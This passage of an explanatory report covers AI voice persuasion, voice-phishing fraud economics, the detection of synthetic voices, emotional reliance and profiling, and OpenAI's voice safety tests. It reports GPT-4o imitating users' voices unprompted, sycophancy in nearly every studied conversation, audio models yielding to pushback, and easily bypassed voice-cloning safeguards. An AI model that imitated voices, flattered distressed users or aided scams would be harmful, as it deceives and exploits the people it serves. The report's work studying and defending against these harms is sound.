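- **Changing an opinion differs from prompting an action.** In text experiments, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that information about an issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour. How much people felt they had learned had a correlation of 0.85 with attitude change and −0.16 with behaviour change. Renewing a contract is an action, so an agent that has time for fewer facts may not sell any less.

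### An experiment that could settle the matter

Researchers could answer all three questions in one experiment by using the same language model, the same policy issues and a shared list of checked arguments. The method would follow the text experiments, with ten-minute conversations and these randomly assigned groups:

- **Text:** the AI types replies as short as spoken ones, and they appear at speaking speed.
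- **Flat voice:** the AI speaks in an even, neutral voice.
- **Adaptive voice:** the AI uses the same arguments but changes its pitch, pace and pauses according to how the listener sounds.
- **Borrowed adaptation:** the voice varies just as much, but follows the changes from somebody else's call.
- **Human callers:** trained debaters or canvassers use the same arguments.
- **Control:** the AI talks about something neutral.

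Comparing the flat voice with text would show what speech adds, and comparing each AI voice with the human callers would show which is more persuasive. The borrowed adaptation is included because an expressive voice may persuade people simply by being livelier. To show that responding to the particular listener helps, the adaptive voice would have to be more persuasive than the borrowed adaptation.

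Human callers also choose their own wording, so a difference in results between them and the AI might not come from the voice. To test this, the experiment could add a group in which software repeats a human caller's words in the AI's flat voice. All participants should receive the same notice that they might be talking to a person or an AI, because knowing which it is could change how they respond.

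Testing the speed argument would require two more groups, in which the AI and the human persuaders type without a length limit. The claim-density account predicts that the AI would lead by about 4 points in typed conversations and by under 2 on the phone. If researchers counted the claims and found that the AI still led by 4 points when both callers made the same number, that would be evidence against the account.

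Such an experiment would be large but feasible. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, it would need approximately:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,570 people per group. The human callers would spend about 260 hours on the phone. Detecting a 2-point difference in how much the AI's lead changes between text and speech would take twice as many people per group, because it involves four uncertain averages instead of two. The researchers would also need more than a handful of callers, or the result would depend too much on whom they hired.

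Participants should rate their opinion at the end of the call and also make a decision that requires them to give something up. The researchers should check weeks later whether they kept to that decision. The rating alone wouldn't be enough, because participants may have reason to agree with whoever is calling, as the borrowers in the debt-collection study did. The lender in that study cared whether they paid.

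## Fraud and impersonation by synthetic voice

Voice phishing is phone fraud that seeks money or confidential information. An hour after his renewal call, the broadband customer might get a call from another friendly voice that claims to represent his provider, offers the same discount and asks for his card number. If the caller is a criminal's voice system, it can use everything that makes a legitimate agent persuasive, and it can also lie.

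### What automation changes

A scam makes money when the calls that succeed pay for all the ones that fail:

break-even success rate = cost per call / average amount stolen

Suppose a successful scam call brings in $1,000. If each call costs $5 in a human caller's time, one call in 200 has to succeed for the criminal to break even. A voice system that cuts the cost to 50 cents lowers that to one in 2,000, so a criminal can profit from a story that almost everyone sees through.

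Automation also lets a fraudster hold as many conversations at once as they can pay for, including in languages they don't speak.

Synthetic speech can also imitate someone the listener knows. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, demonstrated this by cloning its own president's voice from publicly available videos, according to Notebookcheck. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites fraudulent robocalls that mimicked President Joe Biden's voice during the 2024 US primaries.

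A criminal can use a cloned voice without automating the conversation. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes how a man called Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, and said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played a short recording of the daughter's cloned voice, sounding panicked, and Del Mastro wired him $5,400. The man did the talking himself, so the clone only had to be convincing for a few seconds.

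### An experiment with 4,100 people

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, tested how US adults respond to scam calls from six AI voice systems and from human callers. The systems were Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. The five scams were a fake MasterCard account-support call, a fake Gmail account-support call, a donation request, a story involving the police and a grandmother, and a call from a sister in distress.

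Each of the 4,100 participants heard one recording or read one transcript rather than receiving a live call, then rated the caller and said whether they would comply. Across all five scams, 16.5% said they would or might comply.

The sister in distress, who spoke in a cloned voice, had the highest figure, 36.1%, but this also combines "yes" and "maybe" answers. According to Help Net Security, only 6.5% said yes, so about 30% were unsure. If the experiment's 37 groups were of similar size, roughly seven people said yes to the sister and 32 said maybe. The 36.1% figure doesn't mean that a third of people would hand over money, but the "maybe" answers still matter because a caller who keeps someone on the line can try again.

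The scam's story strongly affected how people responded. Compared with the MasterCard call, the odds of a "yes" or "maybe" were about three times as high for the donation and grandmother scams and 5.3 times as high for the sister scam. The Gmail call was no more effective than the MasterCard call. When a human caller asked for the donation, 32.6% would or might have complied, close to the figure for the sister's cloned voice.

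The sister's voice was cloned from a researcher none of the participants knew, so the 36.1% measures how people respond to a story about a relative, not to a relative's voice. In a small experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends, calls from a trusted number in a cloned familiar voice were highly persuasive, but the sample was too small to estimate how often such calls would succeed.

The recordings could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Participants were under no pressure, which may have made them more careful than someone with a crying caller on the line. They also had nothing to lose by answering "maybe". The researchers had cut out the systems' refusals, disclaimers and turn-taking beeps, so the calls ran more smoothly than they would with some commercial products.

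*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, 2024) reports an experiment with live calls in which an AI caller persuaded many of 240 participants to reveal sensitive information, including some who had been explicitly warned about voice phishing. But the participants were playing employees of a fictitious company, according to the later published version. People may guard an invented company's secrets less carefully than their own.

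Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, reports on a text experiment on romance scams in which chatbots got 46% of people to install a suspicious app, compared with 18% for human scammers. Installing an app is stronger evidence of persuasion than saying "maybe", but the result may not carry over to speech.

### Why the script matters more than the voice

Heiding and colleagues' participants rated each caller's persuasiveness on a five-point scale. Each step up multiplied the odds that a listener would or might comply by 2.58, enough to raise a 10% share of listeners to about 22%. How human the caller sounded did not help predict compliance once the analysis included the other ratings.

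One reason is that listeners who thought a caller sounded human also tended to find the caller persuasive and trustworthy, so the rating for human-likeness added little new information. Some people also kept engaging with a caller they took for a machine, including one participant who, in an interview, compared the caller to software repeating what a programmer had given it.

The voice may still matter. A natural voice may be part of what makes a caller persuasive, in which case the analysis would count its effect as persuasiveness. Most of the voices sounded quite human, so the experiment is weak evidence about crude ones. Some listeners may also have called the caller persuasive because they had already decided to comply. The safest conclusion is that recognising a voice as artificial does not by itself protect people from a good script.

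### Comparing AI with low-paid callers

Heiding and colleagues argue that the main danger is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. They estimate that a scammer who paid a human caller the US average of $34.55 an hour would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would make a profit of $1–3 an hour.

Help Net Security objects that scammers don't pay American wages. Scam centres in Southeast Asia have run phone fraud for years with much cheaper labour. The paper's estimates support this objection. A human caller who costs $34.55 an hour loses $27 an hour, so the calls must bring in about $7.55 an hour before wages. If the success rate and other costs stayed the same, human calls would be profitable at any wage below $7.55. At an assumed wage of $3, they would make about $4.55 an hour, more than any of the AI systems.

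A slightly lower success rate would also turn the profits for AI into losses. The estimates don't include the $16,120 that Heiding and colleagues allow for developing a system. A single phone line would have to call around the clock for 226 to 655 days to recover that cost.

But software can run 100 calls at once, which would recover the same development cost in two to seven days if the success rate held up. A scam centre using human callers would need 100 times as many people who speak the right language to make 100 times as many calls. Voice phishing was already profitable without AI, and AI's main economic advantage is that it makes the fraud easier to expand.

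### Why listening is a poor defence

Heiding and colleagues' listeners correctly called 70.3% of the synthetic voices artificial. That sounds like a useful skill, but they also called about 67% of the human voices artificial. To find out how much such a judgement is worth, divide one rate by the other:

change in odds = share of synthetic voices called artificial / share of human voices called artificial

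The ratio is 70.3 / 67, or about 1.05. Suppose one scam call in ten uses a synthetic voice. If a listener thinks a caller is a machine, the probability that it is one rises only from 10% to 10.4%.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, found that people could do somewhat better. They collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people in an online game, using clips from 138 speech generators. They compared the results with a 2021 study that used the same game and 13 older generators:

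| Listeners | Synthetic voices called artificial | Human voices called artificial | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 70.3% | About 67% | × 1.05 |
| 2021 game | 72.9% | 27.3% | × 2.7 |
| Müller and Choong | 71.2% | 35.9% | × 2.0 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial generators only | 61.3% | 35.9% | × 1.7 |

The game was easier than a phone call in several ways. Players could replay each clip, and they learned after every answer whether they had been right, while someone who hangs up on a caller gets no such feedback. Players' accuracy rose from 67.0% in the first five rounds to 71.0% after more than 15. The clips also weren't scams. Heiding and colleagues found that their scam scripts made people more suspicious, so their listeners may have judged some human callers by what they said rather than how they sounded.

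Müller and Choong's main finding is that people have become more suspicious of real voices since 2021, while their accuracy at identifying synthetic ones has barely changed. The recordings may explain part of this shift, since some of the real clips in the newer game come from collections published after 2021. But if the shift is real, honest callers such as the broadband provider's human staff would often have to convince customers that they aren't machines.

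*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment, in which 22 people heard 16 short scam clips, half of them synthetic, and gave the right answer only 37.5% of the time. Participants could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers counted as wrong, so someone who picked among the three answers at random would have scored 33%. The researchers describe the result as worse than chance because they set chance at 50%.

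In a separate calculation that allows for any general tendency to answer "human" or "AI", listeners could barely tell human and AI voices apart. This is consistent with Heiding and colleagues' result, but the calculation is based on only two synthetic voices and two human ones, all American and male, in clips of 10 to 15 seconds.

When explaining their answers, many participants cited pauses, breaths and "um" as signs of a person, and a smooth or flat delivery as a sign of a machine. The scripts for the human and synthetic versions contained the same hesitations, so these clues did not help tell them apart. Participants were often confident in their wrong answers, and those who had attended cybersecurity training still misjudged an average of 9.6 out of 16 clips.

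Listeners' expectations can also lead them to mistake a synthetic voice for a human one. Digital Trends reports research at Abertay University in which people often made this mistake with synthetic Scottish voices. They made it more often when the voices used regional dialect, which people don't expect from a machine.

### Automatic detection

A detector gives each recording a score for how likely it is to be synthetic, and its operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A low threshold catches more synthetic voices but flags more real ones. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common:

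equal error rate = share of real voices flagged = share of synthetic voices missed

Guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%, and a perfect detector has one of 0%.

A detector with an equal error rate of 5% can still produce more false alarms than correct ones if synthetic voices are rare. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 use synthetic voices. The detector would catch 95 of those but also flag 4,995 real callers, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. The bank would probably raise the threshold to reduce false alarms and accept missing more synthetic voices. To choose a threshold, it needs both error rates at each setting, but the equal error rate describes only the setting where the two are equal.

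Müller and Choong ran an automatic detector on the clips in their game. It was right 94.5% of the time, which would correspond to an equal error rate of about 5.5% if it misjudged real and fake clips at the same rate. On four of the ten families of generators, it was right more than 99% of the time. It did worst on two newer kinds, with 84.7% on diffusion models and 83.7% on generators that produce speech with a language model, the kind that dominates open-source speech generation.

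Even these results may be optimistic. The detector was trained partly on public data, and the test clips came from public collections, so some of the fakes may have resembled ones in its training data. Müller and Choong note that detectors often fail on generators absent from their training data. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells one of the commercial generators in the test.

The game didn't use telephone audio. Phone lines usually remove high frequencies and compress the rest, which can hide traces of synthesis and make real voices sound less natural. A bank that wants to screen calls should therefore ask for error rates on phone recordings, including speech from generators released after the detector was trained.

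Software can also look for signs of a scam in what the caller says, which would work against human callers too. In *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone*, Kang, Choi and colleagues tested open language models on four tasks involving voice phishing conversations. Some large models performed consistently across several tasks, but accuracy in identifying a call's topic and the conversation's structure was low.

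### Watermarks, consent checks and calling back

A speech generator can hide a watermark in its output, a signal that people can't hear but matching software can find. The watermark can help investigators trace a recording to a particular company's generator. But a voice without a watermark may still be synthetic, because a criminal can use a generator that doesn't add one.

Consent checks apply earlier, when someone asks a company to clone a voice. The company can require evidence that the voice's owner agrees. Strict checks could stop a casual impersonator, but according to *Here's how deepfake vishing attacks work*, Consumer Reports found in March 2025 that people could bypass the safeguards on cloning services with minimal effort. Even strict checks can't prevent scams that use an ordinary stock voice, such as a fake call from a bank.

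Calling back works however good the fake voice is, because the customer hangs up and dials the number on his bill, and doesn't have to judge whether the caller sounded real. The number his phone displays is unreliable because a scammer can fake it. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues made scam calls without warning to 3,000 people at a university, and found that faking the caller's number made the scam more successful.

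The person who receives the call also has to choose how to check it. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do* describes a reported $108 million fraud against the Italian private bank Fideuram in 2026. The criminals sent a WhatsApp message posing as the group's chief executive, then phoned using an AI imitation of a lawyer's voice. The call may have seemed to confirm the message, even though the same criminals were behind both.

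People under pressure may not think of calling back. Del Mastro phoned her daughter only after sending the money, and found her at work. Help Net Security therefore recommends that families agree on a code word in advance, and that companies never make a payment or reset a password on the basis of an incoming call alone. The broadband provider could help by never asking for card details on calls it makes and by letting customers renew through the number on their bill. Legal rules on artificial-voice calls also offer some protection, but they mainly restrain callers who intend to follow the law.

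### Reported losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives these figures:

| | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| AI share | 2.2% | 4.3% |

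These figures don't separate AI voices from other uses of AI. The FBI's description, reproduced in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, also covers fake social profiles, identity documents and videos. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. That leaves about $261 million for everything else, including fake bank calls and calls in a relative's cloned voice. Losses to voice fraud could be higher than that, since some investment scams may also have used synthetic voices.

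The average complaint that mentioned AI involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams made up 71% of the AI-related losses but only about 41% of losses overall, and they tend to involve large losses with or without AI. The higher average therefore doesn't show that AI makes a given fraud more costly.

The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Victims can mention AI only if they suspect it, and many never will. Other victims may blame AI for a call that a person made.

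Figures on attacks against companies also don't separate AI callers from human ones. Tech.co's *Voice-Based Phishing Sees a “Significant Surge”* cites a security report in which voice phishing, by human or AI callers, was the first step in 11% of intrusions in 2025, compared with 6% for email phishing.

Surveys of the public are even less reliable. In one by Hiya, which sells call protection, one in four Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year, according to TechRadar's *Deepfake worries hit a new high*. But listeners in the study by Heiding and colleagues mistook about two-thirds of human callers for machines. If people are that suspicious of human callers, a survey could produce Hiya's figure even if no caller had used a synthetic voice.

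## Emotional reliance and profiling from the voice

A voice system can harm people even when no one is using it for fraud. A lonely person may come to depend on a companion that works as its maker intended, and a company may infer private facts about its customers from how they speak. Researchers have studied reliance in a large randomised trial and several smaller studies. The evidence on profiling is more limited, and some of it consists of forecasts.

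### A month with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by text or with the chatbot speaking in a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants were supposed to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day but could continue for longer.

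The trial had four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use of it. Chance decided who got which version of ChatGPT, but participants themselves decided how long to use it, so the results differ in what they can prove:

| Comparison | Randomised? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | Yes | No significant effect on any outcome |
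| Personal, non-personal or open-ended topics | Yes | No significant effect on any outcome |
| More or less time with the chatbot | No | Heavier users had worse outcomes |
| More or less trust in the chatbot and attraction to it | No | More trust and attraction went with more dependence and problematic use |

Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were already struggling may have talked for longer. To find out which, researchers would also have to randomise the length of use.

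The trial could have missed small effects of voice. If the three versions had equal numbers of users, each had about 327, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for users' starting scores would make smaller differences detectable, but serious harm to a few users could still have little effect on the average. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse for people than not using one.

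An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable to voice. After controlling for usage time, it found that both voice groups reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than the text group. With longer use of the neutral voice, however, people socialised less and had more problematic use than those who typed.

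Controlling for time can undo the randomisation, because the version someone receives may affect how long they use it. Suppose voice leads people who are having a bad month to talk for twice as long as they would have typed, and has no other effect. A comparison of people who all spent ten minutes a day would then match typists having a bad month with talkers having a better one, and voice would seem to have helped. The unadjusted comparison deserves more weight, and *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) also cites the trial as finding no significant effect of voice on loneliness or socialising.

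Phang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so the starting scores already included any effect of the first few days. Among people who started out highly dependent, dependence fell more with the engaging voice than with text. This is the opposite of what one would expect if expressive voices kept vulnerable users dependent, though it is a result for one subgroup among several.

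### Studies that find benefits

Several studies of older adults report that voice devices reduced loneliness. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes 291 older people who lived alone with an AI smart speaker. Frequent users were less lonely two months later, but they had chosen to use it that often. The review also describes a 12-week study of 50 older people with chronic pain, who all did conversational routines with a voice assistant twice a day. Loneliness fell significantly in the group that did an enhanced version of the routine.

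People aged 75 and over also reported less loneliness after using an Amazon Alexa device, according to *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*. Some of the improvement in such studies may come from the device's novelty or the researchers' attention. A video assistant may also help more than an audio one. In a comparison described in *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, the median loneliness score fell by 0.45 with video and 0.15 with audio, from an overall average of 1.85.

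The benefit also depends on what the companion replaces. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a human peer worked better than texting an AI companion, although the peers had met briefly in person beforehand. A companion may therefore help someone who would otherwise watch television alone, but do harm if it replaces a daily call to a friend.

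Few studies last long enough to show that happening. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and covered chatbots in general. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness later when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict later connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

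Using an AI companion and depending on one may also have different consequences. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human contacts. Among the users, those who were more dependent were lonelier. The survey didn't separate voice from text, and it collected data only once, so it can't show whether dependence or loneliness came first. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review from July 2026, concludes that researchers have documented dependence in some groups of users but have not measured how much of it AI causes in the population.

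### From a warm answer to reliance

Reading tone could contribute to reliance in a simple way. Someone who lives alone sounds upset, and the companion notices and answers warmly. She feels better, talks for longer and comes back the next evening, until she would rather talk to the companion than to her sister. The evidence for each step varies:

1. **The system detects distress.** Luo and colleagues' tests suggest that models are poor at this when the feeling is mild and the words are neutral. But a companion may not need to read tone, because people often tell it what is wrong.
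2. **A warm answer makes her feel supported.** Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had people type to an AI or a human stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience. Both had instructions to be supportive. People rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, even if they had asked for a human.
3. **She comes back.** After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Chance decided who talked to whom, so this is good evidence of a change in preference, though people stated it minutes later and on a form.
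4. **The companion replaces people.** Shi and colleagues also analysed the four-week ChatGPT trial. The share of people who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

In the ChatGPT trial, preference for AI rose by 11.6 points among people assigned to personal conversations and fell by 1.2 among those assigned to non-personal ones. But 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group already preferred AI at the start, a bigger gap than chance would normally produce in groups of this size. The conclusion that the topic of conversation affected preference therefore relies on the researchers' adjustment for starting preferences. Preferring AI is also much weaker than depending on it, and the topic did not significantly affect dependence.

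None of these studies randomly varied the warmth of the AI's words. In the trial, the odds that someone preferred AI at the end roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how often the AI validated their feelings. But the odds rose almost as much for people who shared more problems, and sharing problems gives the AI more feelings to validate.

The closest thing to a randomised test of warmth is the comparison between the engaging and neutral voices, which did not differ significantly in their effect on dependence. That comparison tested a generally expressive manner, though, not a voice that softens when someone sounds upset. None of these studies tested whether a warm response to audible distress makes the conversation longer. A company that earns more when people talk for longer has a reason to test this. Shi and colleagues suggest that a system should encourage users in emotional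 conversations to contact other people. Some laws now address the effects of companion chatbots on vulnerable users.

### Agreement with emotional speakers

Relying on an AI companion could be more harmful if it agrees with everything an upset person says. For example, a user might say that her sister has always hated her, and the companion might agree because the user sounds hurt. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

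Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied spoken conversations between 452 people and GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far. In each conversation, the AI argued that it had, argued that it hadn't, or had no assigned position. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and the AI was not instructed to persuade anyone. Another 164 people recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

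Opinions moved towards whichever position the AI was assigned, and moved further when that position was pro-feminist. An AI with no assigned position also moved people in the pro-feminist direction. A judge model found sycophancy in nearly every conversation, either as praise or as disagreement too soft to challenge the user's view. Sycophancy was unrelated to how much opinions changed, but it affected how people experienced the conversation.

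Almost every conversation was labeled sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison, so the lack of a relationship with opinion change is weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't affect opinions. The experiment also didn't compare calm users with emotional ones. A separate speech generator voiced GPT-4o's words, which suggests the system was a cascade. If so, the model received only a transcript of what users said and could not have detected from the voice that someone was upset.

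*Hearing is Believing?* comes closer to testing the effect of the voice. It asks audio models a question, has the user push back against the answer, and counts how often the model gives in. It plays the speech at half, normal and one and a half times normal speed. Models tended to give in more when the speech was faster, though there were a fair number of exceptions. A sped-up recording of a calm person isn't an emotional voice, although fast speech can be a sign of agitation. The recording may also be harder to understand.

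A direct test would play the same mistaken claim in a calm voice and a distressed one, and count how often the system corrects each version. The test should also cover memory, because people talk to companions repeatedly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that, in text, stored user profiles were associated with increases in agreement of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but with no significant change for GPT 5.1. A companion that remembers a user's troubles might therefore agree with them more over time, regardless of how their voice sounds.

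### What a voice gives away

The sound of a voice depends on the speaker's body, upbringing and state of mind, so a recording contains more than the speaker meant to say. *The GDPR & Speech Data* (2019), which examines speech technology under European data protection law, calls speech a particularly rich source of information, much of it sensitive and personal. How much a system can reliably infer depends on whether anyone can check its guesses:

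| Inference | What researchers can check it against | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Another recording of the same person | Noise, illness and cloned voices |
| Age | Date of birth | People of the same age sound very different |
| Accent | Where the speaker grew up | People move, and adapt to their listeners |
| Some health conditions | A doctor's diagnosis | Few patients, often recorded in one place |
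| Intelligence | A test score | Accent and schooling affect both speech and scores |
| Honesty | What the speaker knew to be true | Nervous people may be telling the truth |

To identify a speaker, software converts a recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, then measures how close it is to the numbers from an earlier recording. Confirming that a caller is a particular customer is much easier than finding an unknown caller in a large collection:

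expected false matches = chance of a false match × number of voices searched

If the software confuses two different people once in 1,000 comparisons, a stranger has a 0.1% chance of passing as one particular customer. At the same error rate, a search through 50,000 recorded voices would produce about 50 false matches. A company that advertises its accuracy should say whether it tested checking one person's identity or searching many voices. Some voice systems have instructions to refuse requests to identify a speaker, but a model can learn to recognise voices without anyone intending it, as some of the speech recognisers in Lebryk and colleagues' study apparently did.

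Age is hard to judge from a voice, and the listeners in Jeon and colleagues' study often disagreed about it. A system can do better than listeners because it can learn from speakers' real ages, but it may do badly on accents or recording conditions that were rare in its training data.

Small samples are a particular risk in studies that try to detect disease from the voice. Suppose researchers record 50 patients in a clinic and 50 healthy volunteers at home. Software that learned to recognise the echo of the clinic would seem to detect the disease. If the patients were older than the volunteers, it could also score well by recognising age. A useful test would use new speakers and new places, and report how well age and sex alone predict the diagnosis.

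Some of this research aims to help the speaker. Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech*, look for signs of loneliness in how older people talk and what they say. A good detector could alert a relative or a social worker, but the maker of an AI companion could also use it to identify the customers least likely to leave.

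The boldest claims about what a voice reveals have the weakest evidence. According to Live Science's *Your own voice could be your biggest privacy threat*, a voice can reveal someone's education, profession, finances and politics. The article gives no accuracy figures, and it attributes some of these inferences to word choice, which a transcript would also reveal. Claims to measure intelligence from a voice have a similar problem, because software could score fairly well by detecting an expensive education.

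Honesty is even harder to infer from a voice, because no known sound occurs only when people lie. Researchers can ask volunteers to read out false statements, but the volunteers have little to fear, whereas a truthful person whose insurance claim is under investigation may sound terrified.

### Unequal prices and targeted persuasion

Tom Bäckström, who researches speech technology at Aalto University in Finland, led a study of these risks that appeared in *Proceedings of the IEEE* in November 2025. He warns that an insurer could raise a customer's premiums after inferring their circumstances from a call, and that stalkers could track a victim across platforms by voice. Bäckström told Live Science that the technology isn't used for such purposes yet and that he hadn't heard of anyone being caught misusing it. He didn't know whether this was because nobody had misused it or because nobody had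 been looking.

He does point to existing work that uses similar methods. Companies openly discuss detecting anger in call centres and online games, which he considers useful and ethical. He is more suspicious of speech interfaces that imitate the customer's speaking style, because they show that less honest uses are also feasible.

Profiling could pay even if it were often wrong. Suppose the broadband provider can renew the customer's contract for $30 a month or try to charge him $36, and he will leave if he finds the price too high. Ignoring the cost of serving him, the higher price brings in more money on average only if enough customers accept it:

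share who must accept = lower price / higher price = 30 / 36 = 83%

If 75% of all customers would accept $36, charging everyone that price would lose money. But if 85% of those who sound resigned would accept it, the provider could charge only them $36 and earn an average of 60 cents more from each. The system wouldn't have to identify why a customer sounds resigned, or be right about any particular customer. This example shows why a provider might set prices this way, but there is no evidence here that any provider has.

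Targeted persuasion is closer to observed practice. In Jia and colleagues' field experiments, the best voice for a sales call depended partly on the customer's gender, so a company could already profit from choosing voices by customer. But it could get the customer's gender from its own records, without inferring it from the voice. The forecast is that systems will infer more from the voice itself, such as loneliness or money worries, and choose their arguments accordingly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' text experiments, giving the AI personal details in advance made it barely more persuasive, which is a reason to doubt that a profile from the voice would add much to a political argument. Such a profile might be more useful for deciding which customers to call or what to charge them.

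Customers can't easily detect any of this, because each one hears only their own offer. A regulator or a consumer group could test for it by calling many times with the same account details and different voices. If an older or more anxious voice regularly received a higher price, the company would have to explain why.

Bäckström proposes measuring what speech gives away, then sending a company only the information it needs. The customer's phone could turn his speech into text and send that instead of the sound. The provider would then learn nothing from his tone, though his words could still reveal a good deal about him. He would also rely on his phone's speech recogniser, which may make more mistakes if he has a minority accent. An honest agent would no longer hear the long pause and flat voice that cast doubt on his "Fine".

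## How voice systems are tested for safe behaviour

A renewal agent that understands every word could still imitate the customer's voice, guess his politics or push him into a plan he can't afford. Developers look for such failures before release, partly through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish in a system card or model card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards.

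### GPT-4o's voice tests

In 2024, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, to test GPT-4o. It turned some of their findings into scored tests.

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI limited the model to preset voices and added a classifier that cuts off the output if the voice stops matching the approved one. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" departure, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. These figures measure the classifier's accuracy, not how often GPT-4o starts to imitate someone, and they don't show how different a voice had to be to count as a meaningful departure. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguard might end more non-English conversations than necessary.

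OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices. The model could still use the content of a recording, for example to name Abraham Lincoln as the source of "four score and seven years ago". Correct refusals rose from 0.83 in an early version to 0.98 in the released one, and correct answers to permitted questions rose from 0.70 to 0.83. The released model still refused about one permitted question in six. With a 2% failure rate, a user who kept trying would have an even chance of getting at least one answer after about 35 attempts if the attempts were independent, though the name might be wrong. The test measured whether the model would name a speaker, not whether it could recognise one.

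In the trait inference test, the model was supposed to refuse questions that a voice can't answer, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to answer cautiously when the sound does provide evidence, as with an accent. The share of suitable responses across both kinds of question rose from 0.60 to 0.84. The remaining 16% could be needless refusals to describe an accent or confident judgments of someone's intelligence, which would be much worse. The questions were also all explicit requests, so a renewal agent that quietly quoted higher prices to older-sounding customers could still get a perfect score.

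Finally, OpenAI compared the safety of GPT-4o's answers in text and audio, using an automatic classifier to grade transcripts of the spoken replies:

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided unsafe content | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Avoided refusing harmless requests | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%. In a similar comparison in an appendix, text scored 0.99 and audio scored 1.0, so which one scores higher may depend on the questions. Grading transcripts also misses harm in the delivery, such as an innocent sentence spoken in a threatening voice.

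OpenAI tested synthetic user voices based on 27 English samples from speakers in many countries, and found no overall difference in safety behaviour between them. But this result has the same weaknesses as other tests that use synthetic speech. Attackers can also use sound itself to weaken a speech model's safeguards.

### What OpenAI tested in GPT-Live-1

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version for free users. It has new scores for harmful content and emotional reliance, but several of the 2024 measurements are missing:

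| Subject | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-Live-1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating voices | Scored | Red teaming, no score |
| Identifying speakers | Scored | Red teaming, no score |
| Inferring traits | Scored | Red teaming, no score |
| Harmful content | Scored, text against audio | Scored, new voice model against old |
| Different user voices | Measured | No result |
| Emotional reliance | Discussed, no score | Scored |
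| Scams and manipulation | Red teaming for fraud, no score | Red teaming, no score |
| Persuasion | Experiment with listeners | No result |

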